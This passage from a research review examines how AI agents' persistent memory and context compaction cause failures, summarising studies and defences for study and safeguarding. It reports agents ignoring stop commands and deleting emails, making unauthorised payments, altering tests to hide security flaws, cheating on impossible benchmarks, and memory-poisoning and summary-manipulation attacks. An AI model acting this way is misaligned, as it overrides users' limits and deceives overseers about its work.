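Repeated attempts from one checkpoint also can't make up for a narrow choice of starting points. Anthropic's computer-use test included 2,800 attempts on each model, but in only 14 scenarios. If one in 20 real situations were vulnerable, a random selection of 14 would include no vulnerable ones about half the time, however often the testers ran each of them.

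## What persistent memory carries into later tasks

Replaying a checkpoint many times works because every run starts from the same state. In normal work, an agent with persistent memory rarely starts from the same state twice, because the harness loads notes from earlier sessions into each new one. A bad note can therefore cause the same mistake across sessions until somebody removes it. Attackers can exploit this, but well-meant instructions from ordinary users can also cause problems.

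### Notes from ordinary work

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then started a fresh session, loaded the note and gave the agent one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of these, the details included a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, an optional check would have revealed a problem. The agent still had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

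Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary question or check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. In one task, the user asked Sonnet to apply the month-end payment settings, which would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet applied them in none of the ten runs without memory, but in all ten runs with a note that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions.

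Other models were less susceptible. The table shows how often each Claude model took an unsafe action in 100 everyday scenarios, such as cancelling a care visit, after chores that all involved coding.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% |
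| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

An agent can overgeneralize when it writes a note or when it reads one. Liang and colleagues distinguish the two errors by comparing the situations where the user's instruction applies, those the note covers, and those where the agent acts on the note. Suppose the agent should act without asking only when deleting scratch files. If the note says "act without asking when deleting scratch files", an agent that follows it exactly does no harm. If the note says only "act without asking", following it exactly does harm in every other situation where the agent should have asked, and the error was made in writing the note. If the note includes the condition but the agent ignores it, the error was made in reading.

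Most notes in the experiment left out the condition, and 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction. The researchers rated both notes and instructions on a five-level scale, from allowing a single action once to letting the agent do anything without asking, even if it affects other people and can't be undone. On average, the notes were about two levels too high. Each Claude model recorded a request to "prioritize speed here" as a lasting goal in at least 77% of its notes about that request.

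Writing notes more carefully would not be enough. A transcript can't be broader than the conversation it records, so any harm it causes comes from how the agent reads it, and transcripts alone raised the unsafe-action rate of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to between 10% and 60%. Notes at the three narrowest levels of the scale still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. An operator can't rely on reading the notes to find the dangerous ones, and also has to test how the agent behaves with each note.

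Notes about correct procedures also caused harm. In another experiment, agents repaired ten outdated software tests, where the code was right and the test was wrong. They then worked on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that an agent can pass them only by cheating. Notes from the repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 18% to 19% for Fable 5. Fable 5 was less resistant than this suggests, because these figures count any run that reached a limit of 300 messages as honest. Among runs that finished, its rate rose from 22% to 34%.

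The researchers also reversed the situation, so that the test was right and the code had a security flaw. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Agents with notes changed the test to hide this flaw in 33 of 60 runs, while agents without memory did so in none of 15. In 30 of the 33 runs, the new test passed only if the flaw was present, so it would fail if a programmer later fixed the code. Most models hid flaws much less often when they had transcripts of the same repairs instead of notes. Across 50 such cases, Sonnet 5 hid the flaw 82% of the time with notes, 3% without memory and under 1% with transcripts. Its notes contained a general rule about what to do when a test fails, drawn from ten particular repairs.

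Requests about tone had similar effects. When users had asked for kindness after a painful event, Opus 4.7's notes raised the share of mathematical errors it missed from 16% to 22%. When users had complained that feedback was too lenient, its notes led it to report flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

These percentages don't measure how often memory causes harm in real use, because the researchers scripted the conversations, chose later tasks that the notes didn't apply to, and loaded the notes automatically. A working agent has many notes, retrieves only some of them, and often meets tasks they do apply to. In one case, even unrelated material changed the result. When Sonnet 4.6's memory already held a user profile of about 2,300 characters, its unsafe-action rate fell from 80% to 53%, because the model wrote fewer general rules. The experiments also cover only one model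 from outside Anthropic, GPT-5.6. Its notes were narrower than the Claude models' but still increased its unsafe actions.

### How the risk changes as memory grows

An agent that has worked for months has thousands of stored items, but counting its mistakes month by month doesn't show whether memory is causing them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox as the energy company approached collapse. The assistant committed more violations over time, such as revealing private information, but so did an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

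The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory. They took a snapshot of the memory after every 200 interactions and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each snapshot, without saving the answers. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent's answer was unsafe, the same model without memory answered the same request safely, and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved.

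One study tested eight memory systems on simulated office work at a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. With systems that searched a long history, the rate of violations due to memory rose to between 30% and 50%. With short-term memory, which supplies only recent text, the rate was usually between 10% and 20% and did not rise. Tests on the Enron mailboxes gave lower rates but the same ranking.

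Results for short-term memory stayed flat because the number of wrong items it could retrieve did not grow. When a patient with diabetes asks about medication, a system that searches by meaning may find another diabetic patient's record from months ago. A longer history contains more such records. A short-term memory has already dropped them, along with anything useful from the same period.

Summaries can also cause problems by combining facts that were harmless separately. In one example, a system had stored two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. It summarized them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had authorized.

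The number of items in the history mattered more than their order. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the history, several systems still became less safe as it grew, although one that organizes its memory as a tree improved substantially.

The highest rates, 30% to 50%, come from a stress test using harmless requests that had already caused a violation with at least one memory system in a trial run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The stress-test rates therefore don't show how often a working assistant would leak something, but the difference between long and short memories is probably real.

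Unrelated memories can also make an agent less cautious. In a second experiment, agents with access to a user's computer had a note describing a routine they had written themselves, and following it would expose passwords. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens (very roughly 15,000 words) of ordinary developer conversations to the memory. As the memory grew, the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and they never warned the user. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions have less influence in a longer text and that frequent mentions of configuration files make access to passwords seem normal. The experiment had only 20 tasks and doesn't test the two explanations separately.

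A harness can check retrieved memories for problems before giving them to the model. Al-Tawaha and colleagues trained a monitor to compare the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved items. It caught 97% of violations in the medical setting and 98% in the university one. Judging from its overall scores, about half its warnings were false alarms. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent answer without memory, but it would be tiresome if a person had to review each one.

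### When somebody plants the memory

In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets malicious content saved in an agent's persistent memory so that it influences later sessions. The attacker usually does this with a prompt injection. An ordinary injection has to work while the agent is reading it, but a poisoned memory can take effect weeks later. By then, the attacker's text may appear in the context only in the agent's own notes.

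The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the content, retrieves it in a later task and acts on it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) followed 310 cases through these stages, using 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The table shows how many attacks got through each stage, averaged over the combinations.

| Stage | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The memory system accepted something | 91.1% |
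| The malicious content was in memory afterwards | 84.2% |
| The agent recalled it in a later task | 76.1% |
| The agent acted on it | 53.7% |
| The intended harm occurred | 50.3% |

The largest drop is between recalling the content and acting on it, so the model's judgement stopped more attacks than the memory system did. The later tasks gave the agent a natural reason to recall the content, so attackers who had to guess the agent's next task would probably succeed less often. The results also come from only one run of each case per combination.

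Chen and colleagues describe a case that could easily happen to the invoice agent. A supplier's document contains a payment instruction that is valid until June 30. The agent stores the payment details without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. This is the same error as in the notes about deleting files, except that here an attacker chose which condition the agent is likely to lose.

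How easily an agent stores planted content depends greatly on the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false statements about the user's wishes in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. With an automatically refined attack that worked across many documents, GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of 200 statements about the agent's actions. The paper also gives a range of 60% to 89%, but describes it in one place as the rate of harmful actions after retrieval and in another as the rate of retrieval itself. It is clearer about the attack as a whole, which steered conversations the way the attacker wanted in 41% to 74% of tests where a separate program managed the memory.

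A user may not notice that an agent is following a rule an attacker planted in its memory. In *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents read a note saying that future expense summaries should name a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement. In a later session, with the note gone, the user asked for an ordinary summary, and the agent wrote a complete one that named the attacker's company. Across 192 cases with content of this kind, agents that had stored the planted rule followed it 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the harness and model. In 56% of cases on average, they followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour.

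These rates count only the cases in which the agent stored the rule. The researchers also made storage likely by asking the agent to adopt a workflow convention and repeating the request if it had not. The main tests used two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a smaller test with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, the agent favoured the attacker's product in a later session 40% of the time after seeing a malicious image on a web page, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

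After four unrelated work sessions, the share of agents that followed a planted rule they had stored in memory fell only from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. Some agents that ignored the rule at first followed it later.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted content for longer. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, adding one malicious passage to the result of a single action and then giving the agent up to 59 further tasks. When all the tasks were in the same area of work, the passage affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs. Tuning the attack to each memory system raised this to between 30% and 71%.

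A long, harmless history made the attack weaker. When the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, the tuned passage affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks, because it had to compete with other items for retrieval. Even so, with a memory system called Memora, the attack affected at least one later task in 45% of runs, and one can be enough to cause harm if the agent handles payments. The study that found risk rising as memory grows measured a different danger, which is that a larger memory contains more genuine entries that the agent might use in the wrong place.

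### Removing a bad memory

If the invoice agent's operator discovers after three weeks that the cleaning firm's account number is false, they can delete the entry, restore a copy of the memory from before the forged email, or wipe the memory.

| Remedy | What it removes | Useful memory it costs | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entry | The false number in that entry | None, if the deletion is precise | Copies in other notes and summaries, files, other agents |
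| Restore an earlier memory | Everything saved since the copy, including notes based on the false one | Three weeks of good notes | Anything planted before the copy, files, other agents |
| Wipe everything | The whole memory | All of it | Files, other agents, the forged email |

In theory, deletion is the least disruptive option, but agents often do it imprecisely. Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up poisoned memories, using the same general request each time, which didn't identify the malicious entry. The agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the useful memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about three in ten cases, they removed the malicious content but also damaged or deleted useful memories. If an agent deletes a note to call suppliers before changing their bank details, for example, the next forged request is more likely to succeed.

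The results depended heavily on the combination of software. With the same three models and a memory system called A-MEM, the OpenClaw harness achieved a clean repair in 88% to 93% of cases and the Hermes harness in 21% to 49%. A person who knows exactly which entry is false could do better than either, but would need permission to edit the memory and would have to find every copy of the entry.

Copies are common because agents write new notes about what they have done. If the invoice agent pays the false account, it may record that the payment went through, which makes the number look well established. Yang and colleagues distinguish planted content that stays in its original entry from content that has spread to others. With the tuned attacks, in 37% to 63% of the cases where memory returned planted content in a later task, depending on the memory system, at least some of it came from an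 entry the agent had written or changed since the attack. Deleting only the original would have left those entries in place. Yang and colleagues did not test deletion, so it is unknown what effect the remaining copies would have on their own.

Summaries are harder to search for harmful content, because they may pass on its influence without repeating its wording. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated online discussions in which one agent was hostile and the others read a running summary as well as the message they were answering. Every summary passed a standard filter for toxic language, but the other agents' replies averaged 0.141 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 when the first agent was constructive. Rewriting the summaries afterwards reduced this gap only from 0.140 to 0.086. Filtering each message before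 it was added to the summary reduced it to less than 0.001.

That experiment used GPT-4o mini, an older, small model. With another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only about 0.015 to begin with. The experiment also concerned hostility, which is different from a factual error such as a false account number. Still, the result suggests that an operator who deletes a bad entry should also discard any summary based on it and write a new one from the cleaned records. Rebuilding from cleaned text was also the fix that worked for the KV cache.

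Some copies are outside the memory. The agents that hid security flaws left their changes in the project's test files, which wiping the notes would not affect. The invoice agent may have entered the false number in a spreadsheet or sent it to a colleague's agent, which saved it in its own memory. An agent can also be influenced even when a search of its memory finds nothing. In *MemHarmBench*'s image test, six agents favoured the attacker's product although the researchers had found no planted rule in the agents' memories. Either the check missed something, or the influence had reached the agents by another route.

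Restoring a version of the memory from before the attack removes everything the agent has written since, including summaries and notes derived from the false number, so the operator doesn't have to search for copies of it. But if the forged email arrived three weeks ago and the operator restores a version from two weeks ago, the false number will still be there. Restoring an older version is safer but discards more good notes, so how much is lost depends on how long the attack went unnoticed.

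Few memory systems make it easy to restore an earlier copy, since rollback was rare among the works Ding and colleagues surveyed. Chen and colleagues tested repairs by the agent, not restoration from a backup, so there are no comparable figures for restoration. An operator who restores the old copy can save some of the later notes by adding them back one at a time, after checking each against an invoice or by calling the supplier. This might take an afternoon for three weeks of supplier notes, but it would be impractical for a memory with thousands of entries.

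A full wipe requires no knowledge of what went wrong or when. It suits an agent whose notes are easy to replace, or one whose memory nobody trusts any more. But it also removes whatever the agent had learned from the attack, including any warning about the forger. The agent may also be easiest to poison just after the reset, especially if the forged email is still in its mailbox. Yang and colleagues' attacks generally had less effect halfway through a series of tasks than at the start, and much less when the memory already held a long history.

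### Resetting on a schedule

All three remedies depend on somebody noticing the problem, which is unlikely if the agent completes its work as usual. A scheduled reset removes bad memories that nobody knows about.

The idea is much older than language models. Long-running programs tend to accumulate small faults, such as unreleased memory, until they slow down or crash. Engineers therefore restart them regularly while they still work, a practice known as *software rejuvenation*. *Proactive recovery* uses regular restarts to defend against attacks. Several machines run the same service and vote on each answer, and they take turns restarting from a clean copy whether or not anyone suspects them. In a common design, the answers remain correct as long as the attacker controls fewer than a third of the machines. Because of the restarts, an attacker can't take over one machine a year until there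 are enough, but has to take over a third of them before the next round of restarts cleans them.

An operator could apply this to an agent by restoring its memory to a trusted copy every night. If each reset removes all the malicious content, no poisoned memory lasts more than a day. How much this helps depends on how soon the agent is poisoned again. Let *T* be the time between resets and *m* the average time from a reset to the next successful poisoning. If poisonings happen at random, the share of time that the agent spends with a poisoned memory is

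share = 1 − (1 − e^(−T/m)) / (T/m)

The table compares two sources of reinfection. In one, a new forgery succeeds about once every 30 days. In the other, the original email is still in the mailbox, and the agent reads it again about an hour after each reset.

| Reset | New forgery every 30 days | Old email read again after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 0.07% | 37% |
| Every day | 1.6% | 96% |
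| Every week | 11% | 99% |
| Every 30 days | 37% | 99.9% |

Daily resets work well against rare attacks but do little when the source of the attack is still available to the agent. Resetting every hour would help with the old email, but it would also remove most of the benefit of persistent memory. Deleting the email, or stopping the agent from saving bank details it reads in emails, would be far more effective.

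The email is only one possible source. The trusted copy may itself contain planted content, and then each reset restores the attack. If two agents share notes and the operator resets them on different nights, each can reinfect the other. Proactive recovery has the same weakness, because if a restarted machine still has the flaw that let the attacker in, the attacker can return as soon as it is running.

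A reset schedule also limits how long the false memory lasts, but the agent can still act on it before the next reset. In the earlier example, the invoice agent paid the false account ten minutes after reading the forged email. A reset at midnight would have been too late to stop that payment, though it would have prevented next month's payment to the same account. Nightly resets work best against attacks that wait for a rare occasion, such as an annual insurance payment.

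Giving each note an expiry date is a milder form of the same idea. The agent loses one old item at a time, and the operator can renew those that are still useful. Short-term memory does this automatically by dropping older text. But if the agent copies a false number into a new note every time it pays the bill, the number never expires. The expiry date therefore has to be counted from the date of the original source, and using a note should not renew it.

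### What memory is worth

Memory must be useful enough to justify these risks, and there is evidence that it can help. With *AgentRewind*, agents completed far more engineering tasks when they kept a short note about each failed attempt than when they rewound without one. The small model that Choi and colleagues tested also benefited from a stronger model's history, although this history was a transcript passed on in the middle of a task.

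In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues tested longer memories by asking agents, after they had finished their tasks, questions about earlier conversations that they could answer only from memory. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77%, depending on the memory system, even though each memory had also received planted content. If the operator had wiped an agent's memory, the agent would have had no record of those conversations.

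The two systems that recalled the most useful information, A-MEM and Memora, also let the attack affect the largest share of later tasks, about 5%. A system that is good at finding relevant old notes will also find a planted note that looks relevant. But better recall doesn't always come with more vulnerability. Mem0 had the worst recall of the five systems and was still more vulnerable than Graphiti, so a company can sometimes get both better memory and more safety by changing systems.

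These studies don't settle whether memory does more good than harm. The researchers who measured harm mostly built situations in which memory would mislead the agent, while the figures for *AgentRewind* come from tasks where a note about the last failure was especially useful. A correct answer about an old conversation also doesn't make up for a payment to a forger. A company that pays 20 suppliers could replace the agent's memory with a list that a person maintains, but an agent that spends weeks on one engineering problem would lose a lot without its notes.

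The balance also depends on what the notes contain. A lasting permission, such as "no need to confirm", saves the user a few seconds each time but can do serious harm on the wrong task. Liang and colleagues suggest recording who gave a permission and for what, and having the harness ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. Asking the user is the stronger measure, since narrowly worded notes still caused unsafe actions in their tests. It would have stopped Sonnet's $1.2 million payment however the note was worded.

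Checkable facts are safer to keep than permissions. The invoice agent can remember that the cleaning firm bills monthly, because someone would soon notice a mistake about that. It should not rely on its own notes for an account number, which it can look up each time in a list it has no permission to change.

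## What is lost when an agent's context is cleared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway because, by her account, it had lost that instruction. She sent messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

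The ignored messages are the best documented part of the incident. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot in which the agent runs commands to delete emails in bulk, one of them labelled "Nuclear option". Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asks what it is doing and then tells it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only a reported attempt to delete emails.

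Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the instruction disappeared when the harness replaced the conversation with a summary. This fits the fact that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But it is an inference, because none of these accounts includes the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. When somebody suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out.

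Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, since Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of her three messages was just that word.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave an agent a similar task and the same kind of instruction, let its context grow to 100,000 tokens, compacted it, and sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorize any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction and deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of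 the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the instruction.

Repeating the instruction just after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an order to delete promotional emails, and repeating the instruction doesn't correct that. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, so a current model might do better. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but can't confirm it.

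### Why summaries lose prohibitions

According to *Compaction*, the documentation for the current version of OpenClaw, the harness summarizes older messages when the context reaches about 75% of the model's limit. It sets the most recent messages aside and asks a model, normally the one the agent is already using, to summarize the rest. It saves the summary and continues with that and the recent messages in place of the full conversation, which stays on disk but is no longer in the model's context. The next compaction starts from the previous summary, so a rule that the first summary left out will usually be missing from all the later ones.

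The model writing the summary may not receive the whole conversation. OpenClaw limits the model's input to about 40,000 tokens and fills half of that with the newest messages. It reserves a quarter for the user's older messages, because these contain requests and corrections. If writing the summary takes too long, OpenClaw can drop the older messages without summarizing them, and it shows no notice of this in the chat.

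*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that prohibitions are lost first because people describe progress in positive terms, as what they have done and what comes next. A summary such as "the rollback is ready and the service is still down" makes sense on its own, but nothing in it shows that the agent was supposed to wait for the release manager's approval.

Summarizing an agent's context also requires predicting what the agent will need. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that about 90% of the failures that compaction caused in their tests were omissions. In others, the summary changed a detail. One coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but in the summary this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the program broke. It had no way to notice the mistake, because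 its next steps were consistent with the summary.

*Slipstream* lets the agent keep working from the full context while another model writes the summary. It then checks whether the summary contains what the agent's next few steps relied on. This method raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. The check should work less well for prohibitions, though, because a rule against deleting emails won't show up in those steps unless the agent considers deleting one.

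### How often rules disappear

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured both the loss of rules and what agents do afterwards. Each test gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. The main experiment had 1,323 episodes with seven models, under conditions including full context, compaction, deliberate attacks and a defence.

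With the full conversation in context, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, models broke one in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. Across compacted episodes, including some with attacks, agents broke the rule in 38% of those where the summary omitted it and in none where the summary included it. To confirm that the missing rule was the cause, Chen added it back to summaries that had omitted it, and the rate at which GLM-5.1 broke the rule with those summaries fell from 60% to zero.

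Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as requiring approval for purchases over $100, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The model learned the general norms in training, so they are stored in its weights, which compaction doesn't change. The company's policies are only in its context. A safety test that covers only the general norms will therefore miss most of the problem.

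The model that writes the summary can matter as much as the model that acts on it. The table shows how often agents broke company policies in 15 runs of each combination of the two.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The first row shows that violations depend partly on the agent, although Chen concludes that they depend only on the model writing the summary. Still, GLM's good record was clearly due in large part to its own summaries. A company could make its agent less safe just by switching to a cheaper model for summaries.

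Chen's compaction was deliberately severe. Lowering the word limit from 300 to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised the share that agents broke from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also raised the violation rate, which had reached 78% by the fourth round.

An attacker can make this loss more likely by planting text for the summarizing model to read. Claude fully resisted an earlier, simpler version of this attack, but its violation rate rose to 65% when the planted text was an instruction to drop policy notes to stay within budget. A filter for harmful instructions might miss that text because it is only a request for a shorter summary.

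In longer and more realistic tasks, an agent can lose its rules and still perform well. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. On average, summaries left out about half a rule with Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 rules with GPT-5.4, and 2.73 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

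Yet benchmark scores hardly changed for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can both read about a million tokens, when they compacted their context many times in a run instead of once or twice. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller limit, did get worse at reproducing research papers when it compacted more often. Salle and colleagues explain that the agents could reread their files to see what they had built, but the rules had been only in the conversation. A developer who chooses a compaction method by benchmark score would therefore not notice that it loses rules.

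Some agents did cheat, but they had started before the first compaction, so the rules missing from their summaries can't be the cause. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the omissions, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

They also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about six times that share of the instructions about how to work (36%) and what to leave alone (37%).

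*Lost in Context Compaction* reports a much lower figure. Summaries and other compaction methods kept only 17% of users' instructions on average. Wang and colleagues made the task hard by placing one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of mostly unrelated material and using mainly small open-weight models. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the share ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the material. The 17% average and the higher figure above both depend heavily on the setting, so neither is a general rate of loss.

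Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to survive compaction by marking it as important, stating that it applies to the whole session, repeating it, or giving it shortly before the compaction. But in the tests that compared wordings, no compaction method kept more than 39% of instructions, even with the best wording.

### Keeping a rule in force

The most direct remedy is to *pin* the rules by keeping them out of the summary and adding them back word for word after each compaction. In Chen's main experiment, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It took about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed.

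A harness that pins rules needs a way to identify them. Wang and colleagues used a small model to do this by reading every user message and adding any lasting instruction to a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. On two-option questions that tested whether a model would follow them, accuracy rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. The small model can still miss an instruction, and the harness also needs a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn.

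A pinned rule is text, so other text can contradict it. When Chen added a fake operator message saying a new policy had replaced the pinned rules, agents broke the rules 17% of the time. Labelling the pinned rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10%. The model can't reliably tell a real operator from an impostor when both appear in the same conversation, so the operator needs a separate channel for changing the rules.

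Another option is to store the rules in a file that the harness reloads. After Yue complained, her agent apologized and wrote the approval rule into its memory file, which survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put lasting rules in a project's main instruction file, because the harness reloads it after compaction. Rules attached to particular folders enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, and compaction then summarizes them with everything else, so a user can still lose a written rule by putting it in the wrong file.

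The harness itself has to load the file, because an agent that no longer knows about a rule has little reason to search for it. Salle and colleagues had the harness save the whole conversation to disk before each compaction and tell the agent where to find it, but this did not improve scores. They did not test whether it preserved the rules.

Of these remedies, only *permissions* work without the model remembering anything. Ying and colleagues gave agents summaries that deliberately left out the rules. Violations occurred in 55% of runs when the agents could take the forbidden action and in none when that action was unavailable. Restoring the rules also helped, but agents that could see all their rules still broke them in 9% of runs. In a later experiment with ten new kinds of task, restoring the rules reduced violations from 62% to zero. On four of the tasks where agents had done worst,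 a summary that kept the rules was as safe as the full conversation, while one that omitted them led to violations in 87% of runs.

With read-only access to her email, Yue's agent could have made its suggestions but deleted nothing, whatever the summary contained. She would then have had to delete the emails herself or use a harness that asked her before each batch. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) applies the same idea to machines, describing tools that store an obstacle's position outside the conversation and check the route before a robot arm moves. The arm can then avoid the obstacle even if the model's context no longer includes it.

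Many instructions are too vague for a harness to enforce easily. It can block payments above $100, but "be careful with anything from my lawyer" is much harder to enforce. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more rules by having a model extract them from the conversation and restore the relevant ones for each new task. A conventional program then checks each action against those rules. GPT-5.5 broke no rules in tests of the full system. However, the program only checks rules that the model has found and matched to the task, so this method depends on memory, unlike ordinary permissions.

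These remedies work best together. Permissions suit the few actions that would do serious harm, and pinned text can cover the many smaller instructions that can't be written as permissions.

### Starting again with nothing

A full restart removes the summary as well, but it can be safer than compaction for rules in the original instructions, because the harness reloads those instructions. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, the three rules against cheating were in the first message. A restart from that message would have restored all three, whereas most summaries lost at least one.

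A restart also removes the unfinished task. If Yue had started a new session, OpenClaw would have lost both the instruction to wait and the request to go through her inbox, so it would have done nothing until she asked again. Compaction is more dangerous here because it can remove a limit on the task while keeping the task itself.

Clearing an agent's context is dangerous when it erases a warning but the agent can still get the task from the harness or its files. Suppose a manager tells an invoice agent in the chat not to pay the cleaning firm until she has called them. An hour later the agent gets stuck on a spreadsheet, and somebody restarts it. The new session finds an unpaid invoice and no warning, so it pays. The person who restarted the agent may never have known about the warning.

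Clearing the context also erases the agent's knowledge of which approaches failed, as a complete rollback does, unless the agent keeps a note like those in *AgentRewind*. Repeating a failed attempt usually only wastes time, but it can do harm if the attempt had a side effect, such as locking an account.

The third loss is the record of earlier refusals. Chen gives the example of an assistant that refuses to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer because company policy forbids it. After compaction removes the policy, the user asks again and the assistant sends the contract. A restart would reload the policy if it was in the standing instructions, but the assistant would still have no record of its refusal. Unless the harness records refusals outside the context, a user could keep restarting the assistant until a request succeeded, much like an attacker repeating an injection.

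### When a fresh start helps

Keeping everything in context is also risky, because models follow instructions less reliably as their context grows. Shen and colleagues tested this with ordinary users and no attackers. When the user gave a rule many turns before the task in a long history, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases. The rate was 1.0% both when the user repeated the rule with the task and when the history was short. Four other large models broke the rule in 9% to 10% of cases with a long history.

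Shen and colleagues also prove that a small risk of breaking a rule at each opportunity accumulates over many opportunities, even if they are not independent. If that risk never falls below 1%, a violation becomes more likely than not after 69 opportunities. The opportunities still add up across sessions, so restarting the agent every ten tasks helps only if the agent is less likely to break the rule at each opportunity when its context is short, as the experiment suggests it is.

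Models appear to stop following prohibitions sooner than other instructions, even when the prohibitions remain in context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules and a long debugging job. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. An operator who checked only for the incident number would have concluded that the agent was still following its instructions.

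The pattern appeared in three of the four models with detailed results, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. The amount of text in the context predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. Gamage used formatting rules because software can check them exactly, and did not test whether a ban on revealing passwords fades at the same rate. Such a ban might last longer, since training also teaches models to protect passwords.

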